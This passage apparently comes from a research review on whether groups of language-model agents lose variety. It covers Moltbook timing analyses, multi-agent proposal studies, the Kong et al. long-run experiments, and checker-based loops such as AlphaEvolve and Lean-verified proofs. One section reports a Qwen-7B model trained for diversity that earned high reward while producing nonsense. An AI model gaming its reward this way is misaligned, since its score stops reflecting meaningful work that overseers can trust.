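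Individual people also intervened. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, and that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents it claimed to have. 404 Media found that the same weakness let people post as any agent. In the first ten days, four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments that Ning Li collected, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests scripts under common control.

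Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents people were steering. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any time. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Li classified accounts with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a value above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced by this measure.

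These percentages are not a reliable count of steered agents. An agent that wakes on schedule still decides whether to post. If it does so with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before, the coefficient of variation is

$$\sqrt{1-p}.$$

An agent that posts on half of its visits scores 0.71, and one that posts on a tenth of them scores 0.95. Neither would count as autonomous, even though no person has intervened. A change of schedule can also raise the score above 1. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval between visits from a few hours to 30 minutes. An agent that followed its instructions and posted 20 times at four-hour intervals, then 100 times at half-hour intervals, would score 1.2.

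Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in the opposite way. Of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their study, 99 were irregular, with median gaps of less than four minutes between actions. They attribute this to automated bursts.

Ning Li relies mainly on a shutdown of about 44 hours in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li concludes from this that human-influenced agents returned first. Elsewhere, however, Li says that agents running on a schedule resumed before people re-engaged, so the shutdown does not settle whether irregular timing is a sign of human influence.

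### What is left after the correction

Moltbook's most famous posts are the least reliable evidence of how agents behave when left to interact. The network attracted worldwide attention because agents appeared to claim consciousness, declare hostility to humanity and found a religion about crustaceans. Ning Li traced six such themes to their earliest posts and found that none began with a clearly regular account. The share of posts about consciousness also fell from 10.2% before the shutdown to 4.0% afterwards.

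People plausibly prompted some of these themes, but the decline could also reflect a change in which agents were active. Models can also start discussing consciousness without a person raising it, as pairs of Claude models did when given only an open-ended instruction. Moltbook cannot show how often agents would have done so without the influence of their owners or the platform's suggestions.

The variety of posts is harder to attribute to human steering. Ning Li measured how much each account's posts differed in meaning and found an average distance of 0.982 for regular accounts and 0.991 for irregular ones. If people had been the main source of variety, the regular accounts should have been much more repetitive. This inference holds only to the extent that timing identifies steered accounts, but it agrees with the low similarity between posts that Li and colleagues found.

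Ning Li also claims that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to each other. The main evidence is that posts get shorter. In threads started by irregular accounts, length fell from 119 words in the opening post to 16 at the second level of replies, compared with a fall from 67 to 38 in threads started by regular accounts. But shorter replies can be just as influenced by the opening post, and only 267 threads reached the second level.

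The number of agents active on Moltbook each day peaked at 33,790 on 11 February and then declined. By the end of the study on 9 March, 92.7% of agents with at least five recorded actions had been silent for more than two days. This silence differs from the repetitive goodbyes of paired chatbots, because an owner can switch off an agent before its conversations become repetitive.

### Groups that write research proposals

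Experiments with smaller groups allow more control. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a research topic and then write one proposal. Most of the experiments used DeepSeek-V3. For each type of group, they ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics.

The study measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a collection effectively contains. A collection of fifty proposals could score from 1, if all were identical, to 50, if they had nothing in common. When five human experts judged which of two collections was more varied, the score matched their judgements 87% of the time.

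The agents' assigned roles strongly affected how varied their proposals were. Groups of junior researchers without a leader produced the most varied proposals, with a score of 8.08, while groups of experts from different fields produced the least varied, at 4.65. Proposals also clustered tightly in groups led by a senior expert and in groups without assigned roles. Those from groups with several levels of seniority were more varied.

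When agents communicated as equals, those told to act as senior researchers produced more varied proposals than those told to act as juniors. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the reduced variety to expertise combined with hierarchy or specialised roles, not to seniority alone. A language model acting as judge rated the narrower groups' proposals higher, giving the interdisciplinary groups 8.50 out of 10 and the junior groups 7.88.

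Increasing the number of agents from three to seven raised the score only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The order of work mattered more, at least at first. When agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's, the discussion started with more variety than it did under the standard arrangement. Splitting the agents into subgroups temporarily raised variety partway through.

Within a single discussion, ideas became more varied from round to round, even as the group settled on a general direction. But separate discussions ended with similar proposals. The Bayesian speakers described earlier showed the opposite pattern, with each conversation narrowing while the full set of conversations stayed varied.

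Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety comes more from the structure of interaction than from any weakness in the models. They kept the model the same while changing the groups, so their results support an effect of structure, but they don't show that structure is the only cause. Groups using GPT-5.1 stayed within a narrow range under every arrangement of roles and communication the researchers tried, which suggests that the model contributes too. Each discussion also had to end in one agreed proposal, so the task required some narrowing.

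### Agreement, tasks and the outside world

Agreement can also be useful. In another experiment, 1,000 agents agreed on an arbitrary choice. Drivers similarly need to agree on which side of the road to use, and doing so does not limit where they can go. A group's convergence on one choice is therefore weak evidence that its output is narrowing in general.

Large groups of agents are not always as silent as those on Moltbook. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents with a task had exchanged over 70,000 messages. Most agents on Moltbook, by contrast, had no shared goal that required them to answer each other.

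The agents in OpenLife (June 2026) act in the open world, so they can get new information from outside, including consequences of their actions that no model wrote or predicted. If they still became repetitive, a lack of new information would be a poor explanation, and researchers would need to check whether the agents noticed and remembered those consequences.

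## Three-model groups over a thousand rounds, 2026

Moltbook's agents had owners, and the groups that wrote research proposals had a topic and had to agree on a result. Kong and colleagues removed nearly all of these influences. Their study appeared in May 2026, and they revised it in October. It is the most direct test so far of the claim that models left to talk to each other must become less varied in what they say.

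Three agents, all copies of the same model, took turns in random order. Each received an instruction containing its own name, the names of the others, the statement "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules", and an invitation to take any action it wanted. The agents had no assigned topic, role, goal or reward. A separate referee model selected which agents received each message, but the agents never saw anything the referee wrote. Apart from the instruction, each agent could read only the most recent rounds and older exchanges that a search program retrieved from its memory.

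Kong and colleagues ran this for 1,000 rounds, three times with each of five models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, and the older GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4. The 15 runs contain about 104,000 messages. Phi-4's text covered a narrow range of topics. Its blocks of text fell into two groups, one about clarifying tasks and structuring responses and the other about feedback, learning and implementation.

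### How far the conversations moved

The main measure is the cosine distance between the embedding of a ten-round block and that of the opening block. The embeddings have 3,072 numbers, but the calculation works the same way with two. If the opening block is (1, 0) and a later one is (0.8, 0.6), both have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 and their distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.192. Over the second half of the runs, the distance rose by about 0.001 per hundred rounds, which is indistinguishable from zero.

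A plateau of this kind doesn't show that a conversation has settled. If the king moving at random on a chessboard instead starts in a corner, its average distance from that corner levels off at about 4.7 moves because the board is finite, but the king keeps visiting every square. A conversation whose subject kept changing could level off in the same way.

Putting ten rounds into one embedding also hides variety. A block contains about 69 messages. Two single messages on the *same* topic were 0.412 apart on average, more than twice the distance of 0.192 between the opening block and the late ones. If the messages in a conversation had an average similarity of 0.5 and the mix of messages never changed, the averages of two sets of 69 would be only about 0.014 apart. This is a rough guide, because Kong and colleagues embedded the joined text instead of averaging messages. Still, a small distance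 between blocks is weak evidence that the messages are alike, and a distance of 0.192 probably means that the conversations did move to new content before they levelled off.

Vocabulary kept growing throughout, but more and more slowly. The models introduced 4.7 new words per hundred in the first 200 rounds and 0.7 per hundred in the last 200. Kong and colleagues compared this with a program that draws words at random, with replacement, from each run's word counts. In the last 200 rounds, the models introduced new words at twice the program's rate.

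Much of that excess probably comes from the comparison itself. If the words of a run were shuffled, a word that occurs only once would have a 20% chance of falling in the last fifth. The program draws words with replacement, which gives the same word only about an 8% chance of first appearing there, so even a shuffled transcript would have more new words in its last fifth than the program's output.

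### Whether the range of meaning shrank

The revised paper includes two measures that don't depend on the opening block, and these go some way towards answering the chessboard objection. One is the Vendi score, which Chen and colleagues also used for research proposals. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of *m* texts, divided by *m*. The table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1 and show how the content is shared out among independent directions of meaning. The score is

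$$\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right).$$

For two texts with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2.

| Similarity of the two texts | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

The score counts two identical texts as one and two unrelated texts as two. Kong and colleagues divided each run into thirds, repeatedly drew ten 16-token pieces from each third, and computed the score. It fell from 7.16 in the first third to 6.96 in the last, a small but statistically reliable drop. If all ten pieces were equally similar to each other, this would correspond to a rise in similarity from about 0.35 to 0.36. However, pieces this short often begin or end mid-sentence, which adds variety unrelated to ideas and may hide a larger change.

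The other measure gives stronger evidence that the range of subjects shrank. Kong and colleagues fitted a topic model, which sorts text by the words that occur together and uses no embeddings. The effective number of topics in a block fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100. The mix of topics also changed less from one block to the next, which suggests that the conversation was wandering less freely. They repeated the analysis with six topic counts between 10 and 50, using ten random starts for each, and found narrowing in all 60 cases.

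It also makes the study less dependent on one embedding model. The choice of model can change the scores, as in Dipkumar Patel's *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026), where the similarity between agents was 0.908 with one embedding model and 0.888 with another. Kong and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rate how similar 200 pairs of blocks were in meaning. The ratings agreed well with the distances, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. But the pairs came from all five models mixed together, so the check shows mainly that the distances capture large differences. It is weaker evidence that they capture small shifts within one conversation.

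### The comparison with Reddit

For a human baseline, Kong and colleagues chose six questions from the Reddit community AskReddit and gave each to groups of three models. They then compared 20,000 tokens of model conversation with 20,000 tokens of the human replies.

| | Human threads | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the opening passage | 0.507 | 0.367 |
| Effective number of distinct passages out of 20 (Vendi) | 11.2 | 5.0 |

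The difference is large and appeared for all six questions, but it is much less clear that interaction caused it. In a larger comparison with 2,000 threads, the researchers measured how far each message was from the first.

| | Second message | 92nd message |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.690 | 0.748 |
| Models | 0.283 | 0.458 |

The gap was 0.41 at the second message and had shrunk to 0.29 by the 92nd. Over the same span, the models' conversations moved further from their starting points than the Reddit threads did. Most of the gap therefore reflects how similar the models' messages are from the outset, which is evidence of what models tend to say rather than of how a long exchange affects them.

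In the six matched threads, the Vendi score rose slightly from beginning to end for the humans and fell slightly for the models. The difference between the two trends is statistically reliable, though it is based on only six threads.

Reddit threads are also open to new contributors, who bring different experiences and may have read the news that morning. On AskReddit, many comments answer the original question and ignore each other, so reading them in order is more like reading survey responses than a conversation. Kong and colleagues partly address this by adjusting for the number of contributors, which lowers the difference in distance from 0.140 to 0.126 and the difference in Vendi score from 6.3 passages to 4.5. They acknowledge that this is not the same as matching the number of contributors. Every model group had three members, so the adjustment relies on the human threads to estimate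 what a larger group of models would have done. A fairer comparison would use a few people who talked only to each other for as long as the models did.

### Thirteen attempts to keep the conversation varied

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of change, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. Six affected only how the models generated text or what they read. The researchers varied the temperature, message length, the prompt, and how the program selected memories. They also removed long-term memory and tried a rule for choosing words that penalised resemblance to recent messages. The other seven changed the models or the groups themselves.

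Temperature had the largest effect. As GPT-4-mini's temperature rose from 0 to 2, its vocabulary grew 21-fold, while the distance from the opening block fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and the distance between runs fell from 0.27 to 0.04. Phi-4 showed the same pattern. At a temperature of 2, the messages were strings of word fragments from several languages, so these figures reflect broken text rather than a conversation that had run out of ideas. Within runs, conversations generally moved most at intermediate temperatures. Separate runs still diverged at a temperature of 0 because the program gave the agents different random names each time.

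The table shows how other changes affected the average distances. Where the researchers tried several models, it gives the range.

| Change | Distance from the opening | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt demanding a new direction each time | +0.02 to +0.09 | −0.05 to 0.00 |
| Roles: explorer, critic and keeper of separate ideas | −0.11 to −0.02 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Longer messages | −0.05 to +0.06 | −0.20 to −0.02 |
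| Penalising resemblance to recent messages | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| One copy each of three different models | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Five agents instead of three | −0.08 to +0.08 | −0.19 to +0.02 |
| A different program for running the group (AutoGen) | −0.01 to +0.20 | −0.12 to +0.05 |
| Unrelated text shown every 30 rounds | +0.05 | −0.02 |

Some of the decreases are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but none of the increases is. For example, separate runs became more alike when the models had roles, unsurprisingly, since the roles had every group brainstorm about research. Chen and colleagues also found less variety in groups with specialised roles. Mixing models didn't help here, although *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports that it makes a group less likely to settle on a biased answer.

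Adding unrelated text was the only change that repeatedly introduced new material. The conversations shifted for a while and then went back to how they had been. This is a weak test of whether outside information helps, because the program never stored the text in the agents' memory, so they soon had no record of it.

A finding of no significant increase also doesn't rule out an increase, especially since most comparisons set three runs against three. With AutoGen, Phi-4's distance from the opening more than doubled, rising by 0.20, yet the change was not significant. The prompt demanding new directions increased the distance in all four models. Pooling those four estimates gives an average gain of 0.043, about two and a half times its standard error. With so many interventions, one result like that could easily be luck, but it deserves a trial with more than three runs. Using six runs instead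 of three halved the uncertainty in Kong and colleagues' measure of distance between runs.

### The intervention that rewarded difference

The only significant gains came from reinforcement learning. A small model, Qwen-7B, wrote six candidate messages at each step and received a reward for each one, which was essentially

$$r = 0.7\log(1-s_{\text{recent}}) + 0.3\log(1-s_{\text{early}}).$$

Here $s_{\text{recent}}$ is the message's similarity to the last two rounds and to what the other agents were saying, and $s_{\text{early}}$ is its similarity to the first three rounds. Training favoured messages that scored above the average of the six.

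The distance between runs rose by 0.26, and the distance from the opening block by 0.40. When the researchers measured from the second block instead, the increase was only 0.09 and no longer significant. The model's output had changed sharply at the start and then changed little. In the transcripts, one run consisted largely of the phrase "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with scraps of computer code. Another kept returning to fragments about mathematical patterns. The runs were far apart because each produced different nonsense.

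The reward did not measure whether the text made sense. A penalty for straying from the original model was supposed to keep the text sensible, but it evidently failed. In 2016, Li, Monroe and colleagues also rewarded their dialogue agents for not repeating themselves, but they gave coherence half the total weight, and their agents kept producing sentences. Kong and colleagues accept that a different reward might work better. Their experiment shows that a model can score well on this measure of diversity without saying anything meaningful, but it does not show that training for diversity has to fail.

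### One model on its own

Kong and colleagues also let a single model continue from its own output for 200 rounds, with the same memory and settings but no other agents. This is the most important comparison for the claim about interaction. The single model levelled off too, and its distance from the opening block did not differ reliably from that of a three-model group for any of the four models they tried.

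Separate runs differed from one another. Having partners helped send conversations in different directions for Phi-4 and a version of GPT-5.6 called Luna, whose single-model runs were significantly more alike than their three-model runs, by 0.28 and 0.12 respectively.

The range of subjects narrowed as the context filled with model-written text, whether one copy of the model wrote the text or three did. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that exchanging messages narrows a model's output more than reading its own messages does. It also lacked a useful control, in which the same model would answer the same instruction 1,000 times with no history. If those answers had covered as few topics as the late rounds did, the history would not explain the narrow range either.

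### Looking for a cause inside the model

Kong and colleagues suspect that the cause is the self-reinforcing repetition that Xu and colleagues measured in single models. They looked for it in induction heads, the copying components mentioned earlier. If "loop" has usually followed "feedback" in a conversation, an induction head attends to the earlier "loop" when "feedback" appears again, which raises the score of "loop" as the next word.

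The researchers identified such heads in Llama 3 8B by feeding it random sequences of tokens twice in a row, then fed it the conversation transcripts. The four strongest heads gave 21.4% of their attention to the usual continuation and 12.9% to comparable positions where something else had followed. Over 759 cases, the usual continuation scored 3.92 higher than the alternatives on average, which under the softmax formula makes it about 50 times as probable at a temperature of 1. It had the highest score of any token in 61% of cases. Its score was also higher in the parts of the transcripts where the heads attended to it more.

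This shows that the induction heads are copying, but not that the copying causes the narrowing. Llama 3 8B was reading conversations that other models had written, and the researchers did not switch the heads off to see whether the conversations would stay varied. Any good predictor will favor a word that has come next more often. The explanation also doesn't match the finding well, because induction heads copy wording, and the wording kept changing. Kong and colleagues call the heads a candidate mechanism, which seems right.

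Their evidence that rare words die out is weaker. After 200 rounds, 92% of the words that had been most common early on were still in use, compared with 17% of the rarest. But a word that appears at a constant rate of once in 40 rounds has only a 22% chance of appearing in any given ten rounds, so much of the loss would happen even in a conversation that wasn't narrowing.

They also tested two other possible causes: sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whoever it is talking to, and safety training. To test sycophancy, they found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3 8B that was associated with agreement and steered the model the opposite way. This cut its preference for agreeable answers by more than half and made it reluctant to agree that 2 + 2 = 4, but the conversations became no more varied. To test safety training, they tried two models with fewer restrictions, which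 did no better.

These results are evidence against sycophancy and safety training as the main causes. Post-training as a whole could still be the main cause, since the less restricted models had also been through it. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training removed most of a base model's variety in single answers, so the obvious next experiment is to run the same three-agent groups with a base model and its tuned versions.

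### Where the conversations ended up

The models' messages became less varied but no harder to tell apart. Kong and colleagues trained a program on short runs to recognise which of the five models had written a message, then tested it on the long runs. It was right 93% of the time in the first 200 rounds and 99% in the last 200. Even runs of the same model often stayed in different groups of similar text for hundreds of rounds, although these groups were not far apart.

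This fits the conversations between pairs of assistants, where GPT-5.2 designed systems and Claude discussed its own uncertainty. It fits less well with the idea that a shared stock of human writing pulls every loop into one region. It also doesn't establish that each model has its own attractor, because all the main runs began from the same instruction and differed only in the agents' names. Testing that would require starting the same model from very different openings and seeing whether the conversations converged.

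An earlier version of the paper suggested that collapse might be unavoidable in closed systems, citing results that the revised version treats only as analogies. Kong and colleagues still think their findings call for caution about autonomous AI science, and the earlier version argued that groups of models are suited to recombining existing ideas but not to making discoveries that change a field. The experiments can't settle this because the agents had no problem to solve and received no feedback on the quality of their ideas.

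## Loops with a checker, 2017–2026

A checker is anything outside the model that distinguishes good output from bad, such as the rules of a game, a program's tests or software that verifies proofs. Kong and colleagues' agents had none. Some loops with a checker have produced results nobody had found before, and these loops are the strongest evidence against the argument.

### Learning Go without human games

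In 2016 the program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from the games of human experts, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and improved only by playing against itself. It played 4.9 million games in three days of training and then, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

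AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position, gives a probability for each possible move, and estimates who will win. A search program uses these numbers to explore how the game might continue, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. AlphaGo Zero plays games against itself this way, and the rules of Go determine who won. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the moves that the search chose and the winner. A better network makes the next search stronger, so the next games are better training examples.

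In the model collapse experiments, models also trained on generated output, which made their images and text deteriorate. Each model copied a sample of its predecessor's output, whether good or bad. AlphaGo Zero instead copied moves that the search had already improved, and the results of the games corrected its estimates.

The rules supplied the legal moves, the position after each move and the winner, but no strategy. The result of a game carries at most one bit of information, so 4.9 million results carry at most about 600 kilobytes. Even this overstates what came from outside, because the rules and the moves determine who won. AlphaGo Zero's skill followed from the rules as a theorem follows from axioms, but deriving it took computation. Epiplexity is an attempt to measure gains of this kind. The same researchers soon applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and the Japanese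 game shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

So a system can learn from only the rules and its own games and become far better than the people who built it. But neither program learned from human writing, so their results don't show whether a language model can surpass the writing it was trained on.

### Generate, test and keep

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and others at Google DeepMind published in December 2023, used a language model whose weights never changed. One problem it worked on extends the card game Set. Each card in the game has four features with three possible values each, and three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20 cards. The problem is to find the largest such collection when the cards have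 more features. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512.

The model wrote short programs that decide which card to add next, and the system ran them to build the collection of 512 cards. Anyone can verify the result, because any two cards determine the third card that would complete a set. A computer can check that, for each of the 130,816 pairs, the third card is missing from the collection. As far as anyone knows, no text had contained a collection of this size. The result is therefore a counterexample to the possibility claim, and accepting it doesn't require trusting a company's account of its own model.

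AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the loop in much the same way:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program and writes an evaluator, which gives any proposed solution a score.
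2. The system puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to them.
4. The system runs the changed programs, and the evaluator scores the results.
5. The system stores the best of the programs that work and goes back to step 2.

If the system kept only the highest-scoring programs, they would soon all be variants of a single one. It can prevent this by running several populations separately, or by keeping the best program in each of many categories, such as short programs and long ones. A conversation between two chatbots has no comparable mechanism for maintaining variety.

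AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The score shows that 48 is an improvement but doesn't rule out 47. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could add up the trip's length, but proving that no shorter one existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of 85 years on one computer.

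### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a useful idea has a chance of 1 in 10,000 of appearing in any one sample from a model. The probability that it appears at least once in 10,000 samples is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.63.$$

The model will probably produce the idea, but a sample picked at random has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing it. A checker that always picks out the idea solves this problem. One that wrongly accepts 1% of the bad samples helps much less, because about 100 of them pass along with the good one.

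Keeping good ideas matters even more than recognising them. Suppose a result takes five ideas, each of which builds on the one before and appears in 1 in 10,000 samples. The chance that a single sample contains all five is 1 in 10²⁰. If a checker detects each idea and the system starts the next search from it, each stage takes 10,000 samples on average, or 50,000 in all. This difference explains Sutton's remark that good ideas are lost without evaluation. The calculation assumes that the score goes up at every stage, so it doesn't apply to a checker that detects only the finished result.

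### New mathematics in 2026

A computer can check a mathematical proof if someone writes it in a language such as Lean, which spells out each step in enough detail to verify. That makes mathematics the field where it is easiest to tell a new result from a plausible imitation.

Models do not solve most open problems they attempt. In a fixed-budget run in September 2026, they solved two of 68 open problems that the research organisation Epoch AI had collected from those associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

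In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. It estimated that the text generated to find them would cost about $2,000 at its public prices for another model. According to Quartz (2026), every problem had been open for at least ten years, and all ten proofs are complete in Lean.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. That is one family for every 11 problems, but it is not quite a success rate, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant. According to OpenAI's statement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average as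 much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that two others depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*). These numbers are a poor guide to the error rate, since nobody could have read all 722 papers in a few days.

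By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

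Readers disagree about the quality of the papers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), credits them with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians do not yet understand. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his own favourite problems. Both can be right, since a badly written proof may still contain a new idea.

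One correct new result is enough to support the possibility claim, and the ten August results with complete Lean proofs are better evidence for it than several hundred unconfirmed ones. The October release is more relevant to Misra's view that models can prove theorems but cannot choose which ones matter. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, so it remains a guess.

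### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, but not that this theorem is the one in the paper. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the motion of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the printed one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

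A mismatch can also change what has been proved. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly any program can solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Anthropic had other copies of the models that wrote its Lean proof compare it with the printed version. A copy is likely to make the same mistakes, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the mechanical check. A month later, Novaknown found no human confirmation of either result.

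Newer claims are at a similar stage. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of Valiant's conjecture, which says that a formula called the permanent cannot be computed with a modest number of additions and multiplications. Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the two proofs give different bounds on how many operations the formula needs. Anthropic's proof has passed three independently written proof checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), but no full human review is on record. OpenAI also says it has proved part of the Yang–Mills problem from physics, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private, so the claim cannot yet count as evidence.

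Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their work. OpenAI denies this. Until the dispute is settled, the Navier–Stokes proof is a weaker example than its fame suggests, because a correct proof can still contain other people's ideas.

It is also unclear how much a checker contributed while the model was working. OpenAI said that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI is still adding Lean versions as it obtains them, so in many cases the formal check evidently came after the proof was finished. If this account is accurate, the model spent hours building on its own text and still produced new results. Sutherland would treat the account as unverified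 until others can use the model and repeat the results.

### Conditions for learning in a closed system

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks when a system could keep improving with no input at all. He imagines an agent inside a sealed system and an observer outside who judges its performance but cannot send anything back in. The agent must therefore learn from a substitute for the observer's judgement, built into the system at the start. He gives three conditions:

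- **Feedback.** The built-in signal has to be informative, and it has to keep agreeing with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage.** The agent has to keep producing a wide enough range of experience, because it determines what data it learns from.
- **Scale.** The system needs enough computing power and memory.

Schaul argues that an agent that learns purely through language can go far beyond its initial data if all three conditions hold. His paper contains no experiments. He says that preventing "drift, collapse or just narrowing" may be very hard, and in 2024 he thought that none of the usual ways of training language models provided good enough feedback.

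The conditions make sense of several loops that otherwise seem to have little in common. (Schaul is concerned with agents that learn. In AlphaEvolve the growing store of programs does the learning, because the model's weights are fixed.)

| Loop | Feedback | Coverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | the winner under the rules | random exploration in self-play | superhuman play |
| AlphaEvolve | the user's evaluator | separate populations or categories | new results |
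| Facebook's negotiating agents | points for the deal, none for English | books, hats and balls | drift away from English |
| Qwen-7B rewarded for difference | none for making sense | rewarded directly | varied gibberish |
| Three-model groups | none | none | fewer topics over time |

Schaul's example is a sealed system containing an agent, Lean, and a list of mathematical conjectures. The agent earns a point for each new proof that Lean accepts, and it can add its own intermediate results to a second list to use later. The observer stops the system when it proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two years later, Alpöge said that Anthropic models had proved a generalised version of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). If the proof holds up,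 the models reached the goal in Schaul's example by a different route, because they had learned from a vast amount of human writing.

Schaul points out that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. For many questions, no program can recognise a good answer. In July 2026 Kirgis and others reported on agents that had to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. There were only two cases, and authors may be hard to please on their own subject. Still, the results are what one would expect if agents do well when they can test whether their code runs and badly when they have no way to check whether their research is good.

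### Does reward extend a model's reach?

Post-training for many language models now includes a checker. The model attempts problems with known answers, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. This might teach the model something new, or it might only increase how often the model gives right answers it could already give.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out with a measure called pass@k ("pass at k"). They drew *k* answers to each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one was correct. If each answer has an independent chance *p* of being correct, the probability of solving the problem is

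$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

which is the formula from the selection example. Take two invented problems. Before training, a model answers the easy one correctly 30% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but reduces the second to zero.

| Average pass@k | *k* = 1 | *k* = 8 | *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| After training | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

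Training nearly triples the chance of a correct first answer, yet anyone who can afford 128 attempts would do better with the untrained model.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than the version trained by reinforcement learning. Lucky guesses don't explain the difference. When the researchers checked the base model's correct answers to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems. In programming, passing every test by luck is close to impossible. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning is "bounded by the base model". But training a model on a stronger model's answers did let it solve new problems.

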